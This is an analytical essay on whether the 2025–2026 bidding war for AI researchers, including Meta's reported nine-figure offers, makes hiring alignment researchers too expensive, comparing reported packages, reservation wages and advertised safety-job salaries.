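# What the 2025 bidding war for AI researchers implies about the cost of recruiting alignment researchers

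## The argument from company pay to the cost of alignment talent

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In experimental work, researchers train a model to be honest and then check whether it stays honest in unfamiliar situations, or they look inside a model for the computations behind a particular answer. Other work, closer to mathematics and philosophy, concerns what it would take for people to keep directing a system more capable than they are. The field is small. Rough counts for 2025 put the technical staff of dedicated organisations at several hundred worldwide, but they miss many people in universities and companies.

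Alignment researchers work for frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others that train the most capable models), nonprofits, universities, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The companies pay them out of revenue and investment. Nonprofits and some academics rely on safety funders, meaning foundations, donors and donor advisers that pay for work on reducing risks from AI. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, thanks the safety funders Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for funding it.

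In the summer of 2025, Meta began offering AI researchers pay packages that reportedly reached nine figures, and its rivals raised pay to keep their researchers. Meta mostly wanted people who make models more capable, which is a different job from alignment. But the skills overlap, so it is easy to conclude from these offers that alignment organizations can't afford many of the researchers they need.

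### The five steps

Written out, the reasoning goes like this.

1. Companies paid nine-figure sums for elite AI researchers. The evidence here is press reports of offers, the companies' denials, and what became of the people hired.
2. Alignment needs people of that calibre. This rests on arguments about what kind of problem alignment is, and on what hiring managers say they lack.
3. Whoever wants such people must match the companies' price. Pay data for alignment researchers bear on this, and so do economic theory and studies of how scientists trade money against the work they prefer.
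4. Safety funders cannot match it. Their budgets and grant records bear on this.
5. So recruiting at the top is too expensive, and creating new talent becomes comparatively more attractive, above all through human intelligence enhancement (raising the intelligence of living people or future children by biological or technical means). To judge this one needs estimates of what enhancement would cost and how long it would take.

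The conclusion compares recruiting talent with creating new talent, so it does not follow from the first four steps alone. Even if recruiting is extremely expensive, creating talent could be more expensive or too slow.

The argument also lacks a premise between steps 4 and 5. Newly created geniuses would enter the same labour market, where Meta could bid for them too. If safety funders cannot outbid Meta for today's best researchers, they need some reason to expect that they could hire the new ones. There might be enough new people to bring salaries down, or more of them might care about alignment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, grants that a related worry is valid in his defence of it, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025): many of the extra smart people would go and build more capable AI. He replies that this pull is itself a problem that needs more brainpower to solve.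 He may be right, but that would not reduce what safety funders have to pay.

### How exceptional the people need to be

The case for a few exceptional researchers over many competent ones usually starts from the claim that alignment allows only one try. In most of engineering, people build something, watch it fail and fix it, so they can learn much of what they need from experiments. Benson-Tilsen argues that this approach does not work for an AI powerful enough to kill everyone if its makers get it wrong. The makers would have to foresee the failure from theory, which requires good ideas, and he considers those ideas the scarce input. Some researchers add that each new original thinker in alignment tends to start in a new direction and does little to speed up the others, so quadrupling the number of research leaders would not come close to cutting the time to a solution to a quarter.

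Sources differ on how rare such people are. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, at the demanding end, argues that the current population probably cannot solve the philosophical problems involved in the decades available. It aims for many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, a level it estimates one person in 10^12 reaches. Among the roughly eight billion people alive today, the expected number is less than 0.01. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a little more modest and hopes for minds "one or two steps beyond Einstein".

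Yudkowsky's earlier list of reasons for pessimism, *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), also treats the right people as extremely rare, but it fits the five steps badly. Yudkowsky argues that paying $5 million apiece to proven geniuses from other fields would not produce great alignment work. Such people made their names where results are quick and easy to check, and may not do as well elsewhere. They would not know where the real difficulties lie, and the funders could not tell good work from bad. He has somewhat more hope for credible promises of large prizes, paid after someone produces good work and kept separate from payments made in advance. If he is right, a funder who matched Meta's price would still not get great alignment work, because it could not recognise the right people, and money does not directly buy that ability.

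In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field, who described a more ordinary shortage, of senior researchers who can supervise others. Plenty of talented juniors apply, but organisations cannot absorb them. For technical research, the strongest current demand was for what MATS Research calls "Iterators", people who quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over the day-to-day execution. These findings summarise interviewees' impressions, and managers are better placed to say whom their own teams could use than who would solve the whole problem. They are still the closest thing to direct evidence on step 2, and they describe a need for experienced people with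 good judgement, including some who found new lines of work. They do not imply that each of these people must be someone Meta would pay $100 million for.

The five-step argument works, and the nine-figure offers matter, only if step 2 means that the people alignment needs exist now, are very few, and are largely the same people the companies are trying to hire. If alignment needs people seven standard deviations above the mean, nobody alive qualifies, so what Meta offers living researchers is irrelevant and the case for enhancement has to be made without it. If alignment mostly needs experienced supervisors, the relevant pay is much lower.

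### What a pay package contains

Packages at Meta's new laboratory include a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares as the largest part, according to Bloomberg, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple's head of foundation models more than $200M to jump*. The salary is paid in cash through the year, and the signing bonus is usually a single cash payment for joining. Salary can be the smaller part of pay even for less prominent staff. Fortune (2025) reported that share options and bonuses at Meta can double or triple the total.

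The shares vest, meaning that the employee gains ownership of them in instalments, typically over several years, and loses the rest by leaving early. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) pointed out that much of their value could also disappear if Meta's stock fell. OpenAI sped up vesting for new employees as it tried to fend off recruiters, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some of Meta's offers went further, with the first year's shares vesting immediately. This helps explain some confusion in the coverage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "$100 million signing bonuses", while the technology writer M.G. Siegler noted that a first-year sum made up partly of shares may not be a signing bonus in the usual sense of a lump of cash.

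Another part of the offer replaces pay that the recruit forfeits by leaving. *Why Buyout Grants Are a Bad Idea* (2025), from NASPP, an association for people who run employee share plans, gives the example of someone at company A who would forfeit $50,000 of unvested awards by leaving, so company B offers a grant to replace all or some of the loss. These "buyout" or "make-whole" grants can be a large part of the cost of a hire. Ryan's *Make Whole Awards, Retention Grants, and the Rising Costs of Executive Recruitment* (2026) examined senior executives at S&P 500 companies. Awards that cited forfeited pay as a reason made up 53% of sign-on awards and 70% of their value. The 70% is an upper bound on the share that replaced lost pay, because it includes the full value of any award meant even partly for that purpose. These figures are for executives rather than researchers, but the mechanism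 is the same. Employers also grant retention awards to make poaching more expensive, which leaves the next poacher with more to replace. A funder hiring a new PhD has no forfeited awards to replace.

Companies sometimes pay for people by buying their employer, or striking a deal close to a purchase, instead of putting the money in their contracts. Three US senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, wrote to the American competition authorities in 2026 about "reverse acqui-hires", in which a large company hires a smaller firm's leading people and takes a licence to its technology or a stake in the firm. Microsoft struck such a deal in 2024, when it hired the founders of the start-up Inflection AI and 70 of their staff. Inflection received $620 million for a licence to its models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the poaching. It used the money to pay off its investors, according to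 the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, so the total divided by 70, about $9 million a head, is not a reliable measure of the price of talent.

Honest descriptions of the same offer can differ widely. In an invented example, Dana leaves a start-up for a large AI company on a four-year contract. The amounts are in millions of dollars, with the shares valued at their price on the day she signs.

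| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Signing bonus | 4 | – | – | – | 4 |
| New shares | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Shares replacing forfeited ones | 6 | – | – | – | 6 |
| All pay | 26.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 52 |

One newspaper could correctly report Dana's pay as $52 million over four years, another as $26.5 million in the first year, and a salary survey could list it as $500,000 a year. Multiplying the first-year figure by four would give $106 million, about twice what the contract contains. If a nonprofit offers Dana $200,000 a year, the company's four-year total is 260 times the nonprofit's pay for one year. The ratio is 65 if both offers are counted over four years, and 2.5 if only the salaries are compared. The $52 million is not guaranteed. If the share price halves before anything vests and stays there,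 Dana gets $29 million. Also, $6 million of the original figure only replaces shares she already had.

### Worth, pay and the reservation wage

Even a correct pay figure doesn't show what it would cost someone else to hire the same person. Dana's value to the company is the most it would rationally pay to have her, say $100 million over the four years. Her pay is the $52 million in the contract. Her reservation wage, the lowest pay at which she would take the job, might have been $30 million. The press sees only the contract, and often not even that. Pay normally falls between the reservation wage and the value to the company, and where it falls depends on who else is bidding and how well each side bargains.

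Her value to the company is also a poor measure of her value to alignment. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) attributes much of the gap in researchers' pay to the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. It also mentions the race between companies, the trade secrets that top researchers know, and the teams that many of them manage. A nonprofit studying how to supervise AI systems has little use for an AI company's training secrets.

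A reservation wage belongs to a person and a job together, and so Dana has a different one for each job she might take. Suppose her best company offer is worth *w*, and that she would give up as much as *m* to do alignment work at a nonprofit instead. Her reservation wage for the nonprofit job is then

*r* = *w* − *m*,

with a floor at whatever she needs to live on. The pay she actually gives up by taking the job is her mission discount, and *m* is the largest discount she would accept. With *w* at $52 million and *m* at $10 million, a funder would have to find $42 million. For a colleague with the same offer who would do alignment work at almost any price, the funder pays living costs and perhaps something for fairness.

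Step 3, the claim that a funder must match the company price, means that *m* is small for the people who matter. The size of the offers can't show whether this is true, because it is information about *w*. But if Meta adds $10 million to *w* and Dana's *m* stays the same, her reservation wage for the nonprofit job rises by $10 million. The offers don't raise the reservation wage of researchers who never receive one, which is nearly all of them, unless they expect one later.

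Refusals are ambiguous evidence of a large *m*. Fortune (2025) relayed a claim by the investor Deedy Das that several researchers had turned Meta down for roles at OpenAI and Anthropic, but those two companies also pay in equity that could become extremely valuable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quoted Altman as saying that if OpenAI succeeds, "everybody will do great financially". A researcher who picks OpenAI over Meta may be giving up money for a mission, or may think OpenAI's shares are the better investment. Refusals also aren't always final, since at least one researcher who turned down an enormous Meta package joined the company a few months later.

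Alignment researchers at frontier companies may be the hardest people for a nonprofit to hire. They already have both the work they care about and the company's pay, so *m* is small and their reservation wage is close to the full company package. But a safety funder has less reason to want them to move, because the company is already paying for their research.

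## The offers of 2025 and what became of them

The first step of the argument, that companies paid nine-figure sums for elite researchers, rests mostly on press reports from the summer of 2025. The figures came from executives talking about a rival and from unnamed sources, and Meta denied several of the figures.

The earliest reports were vague about amounts. Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers* described a planned 50-person team that would pursue superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was personally recruiting for it, with packages ranging from seven figures ($1 million or more) to nine ($100 million or more). Some recruits may therefore have received a hundredth of what others did.

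Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which provides training data to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta itself. That price implies a value of about $29 billion for the whole company. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead the new lab. According to *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*, this was the largest outside investment Meta had ever made. The sum is a poor guide to anyone's pay, though it often appears in lists of what Meta spent on talent, because Meta got nearly half of a working business along with Wang.

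### Claims and denials

The $100 million figure comes from Sam Altman. *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (Bloomberg Law, June 17, 2025) quoted him from his brother's podcast, *Uncapped*. Altman said that Meta had offered his employees signing bonuses as high as $100 million and yearly pay above that, and that "none of our best people" had accepted. Taken literally, the largest such offer would total more than $500 million over four years, well above what reporters later found for anyone at OpenAI.

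Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, responded by telling employees that the company had "a small number of leadership roles" to fill and that the people who could fill them "do command a premium". He disputed how widely Meta was making such offers but did not say how large they were. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, went further, calling the statements about signing bonuses false and saying that others had "misrepresented" Meta's packages "all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

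Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had helped to launch OpenAI's Zurich office, all left for Meta. Several outlets reported that they had received a $100 million signing bonus, which Beyer called "fake news", according to Axios. His denial is first-hand and probably the best evidence there is against the signing-bonus story. But it covers only three people and one kind of payment, and it would still be true if Meta had given them a great deal of stock.

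Within days of Altman's boast about loyalty, OpenAI researchers began to leave for Meta, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote in an internal memo of "a visceral feeling right now", according to Wired, as quoted by Fortune (2025).

Wired also published the most detailed account of the offers to OpenAI staff, summarised in The Decoder (2025). Several people with direct knowledge of the deals told Wired that packages reached $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. At least ten such offers had gone to OpenAI employees, mostly for leadership roles, and they included stock that vested immediately. This account fits both sides' statements fairly well, because Altman could call a first-year sum made up largely of shares a signing bonus, and Meta could deny that it was one. But Meta also disputes the $300 million figure.

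One OpenAI employee told Wired that this was about what it would take to get them to work at Meta. People rarely tell a reporter their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept, and this one is enormous. But it applies to a job at Meta. Some of the employee's colleagues doubted that they would have as much influence there, so part of the amount may be compensation for a job the employee would like less. The same person might ask for far less to do alignment research, or might not want to do it at all.

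### Pang, Deitke and Tulloch

For three people there is both a name and an amount.

Ruoming Pang ran the Apple team that built the company's foundation model, the large general-purpose model behind its AI features. Bloomberg reported that Meta agreed to pay him more than $200 million over several years, which is more than Apple's pay scale allows for anyone except its chief executive, Tim Cook. The package depended on specific milestones, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $200 million Meta was certain to pay.

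Matt Deitke was 24 and had dropped out of the University of Washington. At the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research lab in Seattle, he had started Molmo, an AI system that works with images, sound and text, and he had recently co-founded a start-up, Vercept. Zuckerberg phoned him and offered around $125 million in stock and cash over four years, according to the New York Times report that The Star reprinted as *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). The final deal was worth $250 million over four years, with potentially up to $100 million in the first year. Deitke told the news site GeekWire, as Benzinga relayed, that Zuckerberg had approached him and that an offer soon followed, but he did not confirm an amount. Vercept had raised $16 million in total, less than a fifteenth of its departing co-founder's reported pay package.

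Meta's first offer to Deitke, $125 million, was evidently far below the most it would pay. A rival that matched it would have had to double its bid. Opening offers may therefore understate the price of talent.

The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch. He had spent 11 years at Meta, left for OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and others. Zuckerberg first offered to buy the start-up. After Murati refused, he tried to recruit its staff, and the Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Tulloch that could have totalled $1.5 billion over at least six years. Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned the offer down, and none of his colleagues had left at that point either, according to TheFly, a financial news service that summarised the Journal's article.

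Even by the Journal's account, $1.5 billion was a ceiling. *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a later summary by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, explains that the figure assumed top bonuses and excellent performance by Meta's shares. Tulloch did join Meta a few months later, for pay that neither side disclosed.

| Who | Amount | Period | Yearly average | Original report | Response | Outcome |
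|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed OpenAI staff | $100M signing bonus, and more than that in yearly pay | – | Over $100M | Altman, on *Uncapped* | Meta called it false | Altman said none of his best people had accepted |
| Beyer, Kolesnikov, Zhai | $100M signing bonus | – | – | Several outlets | Beyer: "fake news" | All three joined; terms unknown |
| At least ten OpenAI staff | Up to $300M | 4 years | Up to $75M | Wired | Meta disputes the figure | Some joined; individual terms unknown |
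| Pang | Over $200M | "Several years" | Over $50M if four years | Bloomberg | Meta declined to comment | Accepted |
| Deitke, first offer | About $125M | 4 years | About $31M | New York Times | Meta declined to comment | Meta later doubled it |
| Deitke, final offer | About $250M | 4 years | About $62M | New York Times | Meta declined to comment | Accepted |
| Tulloch | Up to $1.5B | At least 6 years | Up to $250M | Wall Street Journal | Meta: "inaccurate and ridiculous" | Refused; joined later for undisclosed pay |

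The people behind these numbers had reasons to exaggerate or understate them. Altman was trying to keep his staff, so it helped him if Meta looked like a place people join for the money. Meta has reason to play down its offers, since its existing employees can use every published package to ask for a raise. A researcher in the middle of a negotiation might want a high number to get out. The reports also lack figures for many people. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta tried and failed to hire Noam Brown from OpenAI and Koray Kavukcuoglu from Google, but gave no amounts.

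When outlets repeat pay figures, they also sometimes present offers or guesses as actual pay. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) said Tulloch had reportedly received the $1.5 billion package that he had refused. A Chinese article about another recruit, Jiahui Yu, puts his price at 700 million yuan (about $100 million) in its headline, but in the text the writer only supposes that someone so important was very likely among those who got $100 million.

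Still, it seems close to certain that Meta promised some researchers more than $100 million over several years. Bloomberg, the New York Times, Wired and the Wall Street Journal reported similar packages for different people, and Bosworth conceded the premium for a few leaders. It seems unlikely that Meta paid signing bonuses of $100 million in cash. The billion-dollar offer to Tulloch falls between these two claims in likelihood, because Meta did make him an offer but the reported total depends on generous assumptions.

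A reasonable upper guess is that a few dozen people got nine-figure offers. Wired counted ten or more at OpenAI alone, and that count doesn't include Pang, Deitke and Tulloch. The planned team had 50 places, but some of them were presumably at the seven-figure end. The wider market was also small. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, suggested that perhaps only a few hundred people can currently build frontier AI systems at scale.

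None of the three people whose offers had a published figure was known mainly for alignment work. Pang and Deitke built models, and Tulloch's background is in machine learning at Facebook and OpenAI. An alignment researcher who could do the same job might get such an offer, but the reports don't mention one who did.

### The tier below, and what rivals paid to keep people

Most AI researchers, even very good ones, earned far less than the largest offers. Fortune put the pay of research scientists at Meta between $305,000 for mid-level roles and $581,000 for senior ones, with a median around $400,000. If shares and bonuses triple the senior figure, as they can for some Meta staff, the total is about $1.7 million a year. In June 2025, Deedy Das put Meta's offers for AI talent at more than $2 million a year, according to Entrepreneur. The Financial Times put senior researchers' pay at $3 million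 to $7 million a year.

At $5 million a year, the middle of that range, such a researcher costs a fifteenth of the top packages in Wired's report. For a nonprofit that is still a huge salary. But it changes what "matching the companies" means by more than a factor of ten, and there are many more people at this level than at the top. (Pay for safety roles is lower again in most places.)

OpenAI's response was also on this smaller scale. Besides speeding up vesting, it gave employees more stock and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to Wall Street Journal figures in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The top bonus is half a percent of $300 million. OpenAI spent the money on making a large group of employees slightly harder to hire away. It wasn't trying to match Meta's best offers for everybody, and didn't need to, since only a few of its employees had one.

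Fortune (2026) reported that Google adopted a special class of stock options that vest on an accelerated schedule, to stop its top people from leaving for packages like Meta's. Faster vesting is an odd way to keep people, since stock that has already vested gives them no reason to stay. Google presumably accepts this drawback because a rival is offering money now, and people are less likely to turn that down for money promised in year four.

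Start-ups had fewer options. Thinking Machines struggled to keep its researchers even though, according to Bloomberg, it was in talks in late 2025 to raise money at a $50 billion valuation. Fortune (2026) listed five more departures after Tulloch's by mid-January 2026, and gave pay deals that young labs can't match as one likely reason. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $1 billion in 2024 but lost its co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta. Access to a lot of capital was not enough to keep people at these start-ups, and safety funders have far less of it.

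### Who stayed

Pang left Meta for OpenAI after about seven months. OpenAI had pursued him hard for much of that time, according to The Information, cited in Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. Before leaving, he reportedly told colleagues that he was happy at Meta.

Pang's case shows how far a headline figure can be from what someone collects. If the package was exactly $200 million, paid evenly each month over four years, he would have earned about $29 million in his seven months. If the shares only started to vest after a year, as they do at many companies, he would have left with his cash pay and no shares. If a large part vested on the first day, he would have kept much more. OpenAI may have paid him to replace some of what he gave up by leaving.

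Yu stayed for a year and two months. He was one of 11 key recruits whom Zuckerberg named in a July 2025 memo, and he worked on models that handle text, images and video together. In August 2026 he announced that he would leave to found a company because he had come to see something crucial to humanity's future that hardly anybody was exploring, though he didn't say what it was (智东西, *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事*, 2026).

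Tulloch left Meta in September 2026, less than a year after joining, so he can't have collected six years of whatever pay Meta had agreed to. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant. The Wall Street Journal wrote that he was going to Anthropic, though neither company had confirmed this when The Next Web published *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*.

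His former colleagues moved around just as much. By April 2026, Meta had hired five of the founding members of Thinking Machines, though none had joined when it first approached them. Luke Metz left OpenAI for the start-up in 2024, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Barret Zoph, another co-founder, also returned to OpenAI, then went to Google in August. In this group, refusals and acceptances alike seem to have lasted about a year at most. A funder who recruits one of these people should probably also budget for keeping them.

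The best available numbers on how Meta did overall come from Zeki, a firm that tracks the careers of technical staff. Zeki counts how many researchers and advanced engineers a company hires for each one who leaves. For 2025, it found a ratio of 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

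These ratios depend on growth as well as departures, so they don't show that Anthropic is seven times as good as Meta at keeping people. Suppose two companies with 1,000 researchers each lose 100 of them in a year. If one hires 300 people and the other hires 2,200, their ratios are 3 and 22, even though both lost a tenth of their staff. Anthropic was growing fast in 2025 from a much smaller base than Meta's, so growth explains some of the gap, but the published ratios aren't enough to work out how much. DeepMind's ratio could likewise have fallen because it hired more slowly, even if no more people left. Its figure for 2026 also shouldn't be ranked with the others' figures for 2025.

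Zeki's data on destinations are easier to interpret. Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the August 2026 article, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures at least suggest that Meta's pay packages, the most famous of any company's, didn't let it dominate the market, though Anthropic's shares were also a financial attraction.

In 2025, before the offers, the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that 80% of the employees Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there, against 64% at Meta. Because they predate the offers, these figures can't show whether the offers worked. If anything, they describe the problem Meta was trying to solve with money. The problem remained a year later, when Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that several of Meta's prized recruits had quickly left, some of them for OpenAI.

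### The bidding in 2026

The competition continued into 2026. In June Google DeepMind lost two of its most prominent researchers within a week. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, went to OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of the team at his start-up, Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic. In August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other senior researchers to found a company.

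It is harder to tell whether the top price rose or fell, because there is no figure for 2026 to compare with Deitke's or Pang's. The press followed these moves closely but reported less about the money. Tulloch's pay at Meta was still secret when he left, and Fried's report on Metz gives no amount. Talk of $100 million bonuses had faded by 2026, but that may be because the money had moved into a form that is harder to value.

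That form is equity in OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-2026 people expected both companies to go public, and staff who joined before the listings could hope for a large gain. Shazeer is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.ai deal already, so another large salary would have made little difference to him. Fortune suggested that he and Jumper might still have moved for money, because a listing could turn their existing wealth into a fortune that lasts for generations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly worried that new people were coming for the money rather than the mission.

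This makes the value of a company's offer to an alignment researcher less certain. Meta's shares trade every day, so people could estimate roughly what Pang's package was worth when he signed. Before a listing, the value of an Anthropic or OpenAI share depends mostly on what the holder thinks the company will become. Two researchers with identical contracts could reasonably value them at $10 million and $50 million, so a nonprofit would have to offer one much more than the other. It would also have to pay in cash, because it has no shares to offer.

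## What alignment researchers are paid

Pay for alignment jobs is better documented than Meta's offers because employers publish salary ranges in their job adverts. Most ranges fall between $150,000 and $500,000 a year, and companies also offer shares.

### Advertised salaries

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is a fairly typical company job. Someone in it might train a language model to get around the company's safety techniques and measure how often it succeeds. The salary is $350,000–500,000, and a copy of the advert dated June 30, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), still lists that range. What looks like an older version lists $315,000–340,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team*, a job that involves working out how advanced models could become dangerous, pays up to $850,000.

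OpenAI's salaries are similar. Its best-paid safety job considered here, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, involves training AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to avoid harmful actions. Applicants don't need safety experience, so OpenAI is paying mainly for general machine learning skill, which other AI companies want too. The ranges for *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) start lower. These ranges cover only base pay, and OpenAI adds shares and, for some employees, bonuses.

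Google DeepMind offers lower salaries but adds bonuses as well as shares. At the top of the range, salary plus target bonus is about $291,000 for a *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* and about $456,000 for a much more senior job, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training*.

Some nonprofits pay as much in salary as the companies do. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are. METR (2026) offers technical staff $285,548–503,116 and is open to paying "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional researchers. METR says in *Careers* that its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI labs, and the companies' adverts confirm this. The bottom of METR's range is about equal to the salary and target bonus of a DeepMind safety engineer at the top of DeepMind's range.

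METR's pay has risen quickly. In 2024, it advertised for research engineers at $180,000–420,000, and by March 2026 the range for its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* was $250,000–450,000. The jobs are not identical, but the bottom of the range rose by almost 40% between those two adverts, and the current minimum of $285,548 is nearly 60% above the 2024 figure. Meta's offers may have contributed to this, and so may general demand for people who can do this work, but the adverts don't show how much each did.

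Redwood Research, a small nonprofit that studies how AI systems could turn against their makers, offers researchers even more, at $350,000–850,000, according to *Redwood Research*, a page on the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The top of that range is the same as on Anthropic's red team. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for understanding and debugging AI systems. Its job listing *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* was already offering $250,000–500,000 in about early 2025.

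FAR.AI, one of the larger independent safety institutes, pays much less. Its *Senior Research Engineer* lists a range of $150,000–250,000, with more possible for exceptional candidates. Location probably explains part of the gap, since FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries. A research lead at FAR.AI earns $170,000–270,000, according to Jobera's *far.ai* (2026). The job includes building and leading a team, which is close to what the hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research said they lacked. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. If FAR.AI manages this without raising pay much, a nonprofit can still recruit at well under half of what Redwood may pay.

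Governments pay the least. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base pay for senior technical staff. The range is $52,000–109,000 at the European Union's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on the most capable models, and $126,000–175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. In the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, senior technical experts earned $241,000–422,000, and some more than $724,000, before shares. The public figures come from official pay scales and the company figures from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. The paper also puts METR's salaries at $200,000–340,000, well below those in its current adverts, so the comparison already understates the salaries public bodies compete with. Anthropic has advertised a research job at £250,000–270,000, nearly double the top of the British institute's range.

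| Employer | Job | Advertised or estimated salary | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science | $350,000–500,000 | Shares |
| Anthropic | Frontier red team | $320,000–850,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI | Agent safety | $380,000–500,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI | Frontier risk mitigations | $295,000–445,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI | Alignment oversight | $250,000–445,000 | Shares, some bonuses |
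| Google DeepMind | Senior staff scientist, safety | $262,000–365,000 | Shares, 25% target bonus |
| Google DeepMind | Engineer, safety and alignment | $174,000–253,000 | Shares, 15% target bonus |
| Redwood Research | Empirical researcher | $350,000–850,000 | No shares |
| METR | Technical staff | $285,548–503,116 | No shares |
| Transluce | Research scientist or engineer | $250,000–500,000 | No shares |
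| FAR.AI | Research lead | $170,000–270,000 | No shares |
| FAR.AI | Senior research engineer | $150,000–250,000 | No shares |
| UK AI Security Institute | Senior technical staff | $126,000–175,000 | No shares |
| EU AI Office | Senior technical staff | $52,000–109,000 | No shares |

Advertised salaries show what an employer is willing to pay, but not whether good candidates accept. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, close to its goal of 140, but that count includes lawyers, economists and operations staff. Gardhouse and colleagues consider low pay a major barrier to hiring technical people there. They also mention slow recruitment, rigid employment rules and pressure to balance staff nationalities, which higher salaries would not fix.

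US nonprofits also have to report what they pay their leaders and best-paid employees on a public tax filing, Form 990. Job adverts are a better guide to what the next hire will cost, because the filings cover only a few people at the top and come out long after the year they describe. Making salaries public may also hold them down. In a discussion of *Offering higher salaries than social sector peers*, a board member of the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities wrote that nonprofits have to be careful about salaries because the top ones are public. METR and Redwood do not seem to have held salaries down much for this reason.

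*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, an essay on Schneier on Security, argues that universities and mission-driven labs should not copy the technology industry by competing for talent with money. The essay is about science as a whole, where high pay for a few people leaves less for junior researchers. A safety nonprofit with a handful of staff has the narrower problem of hiring particular people soon, and raising salaries is one of the few things it can do quickly.

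### From postdocs to stars

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has compared the pay of AI researchers, from around $50,000 a year for postdocs (researchers on temporary university contracts after a PhD) to over $30 million for the stars of the frontier companies. It estimates that most of the stars' colleagues make about a million dollars a year. METR's top advertised salary is ten times a postdoc's pay and a sixtieth of a star's.

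Epoch AI calls these estimates "ballpark" figures. The postdoc figure comes from a National Science Foundation report, and the professor figure comes from a 2024 survey of computer scientists. For ordinary researchers at frontier companies, Epoch used the pay that OpenAI employees at two middle ranks reported to Levels.fyi. The figure for stars comes from news reports, so it has the same problems as those reports and isn't independent evidence that stars earned so much. The estimates are precise enough to distinguish a tenfold difference in pay from a hundredfold one, but a 30% difference means little.

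OpenAI's advertised salary ranges for safety researchers have maximums of $445,000 to $500,000. If a typical researcher there earns about a million dollars in total, Epoch's figure, at least half has to come from shares and bonuses.

### What shares add

Shares matter more than salary because their value can rise much more than a salary after the employee signs. A company usually fixes the number of shares on the day of the offer. If the share price rises fivefold before the shares vest, so does that part of the pay.

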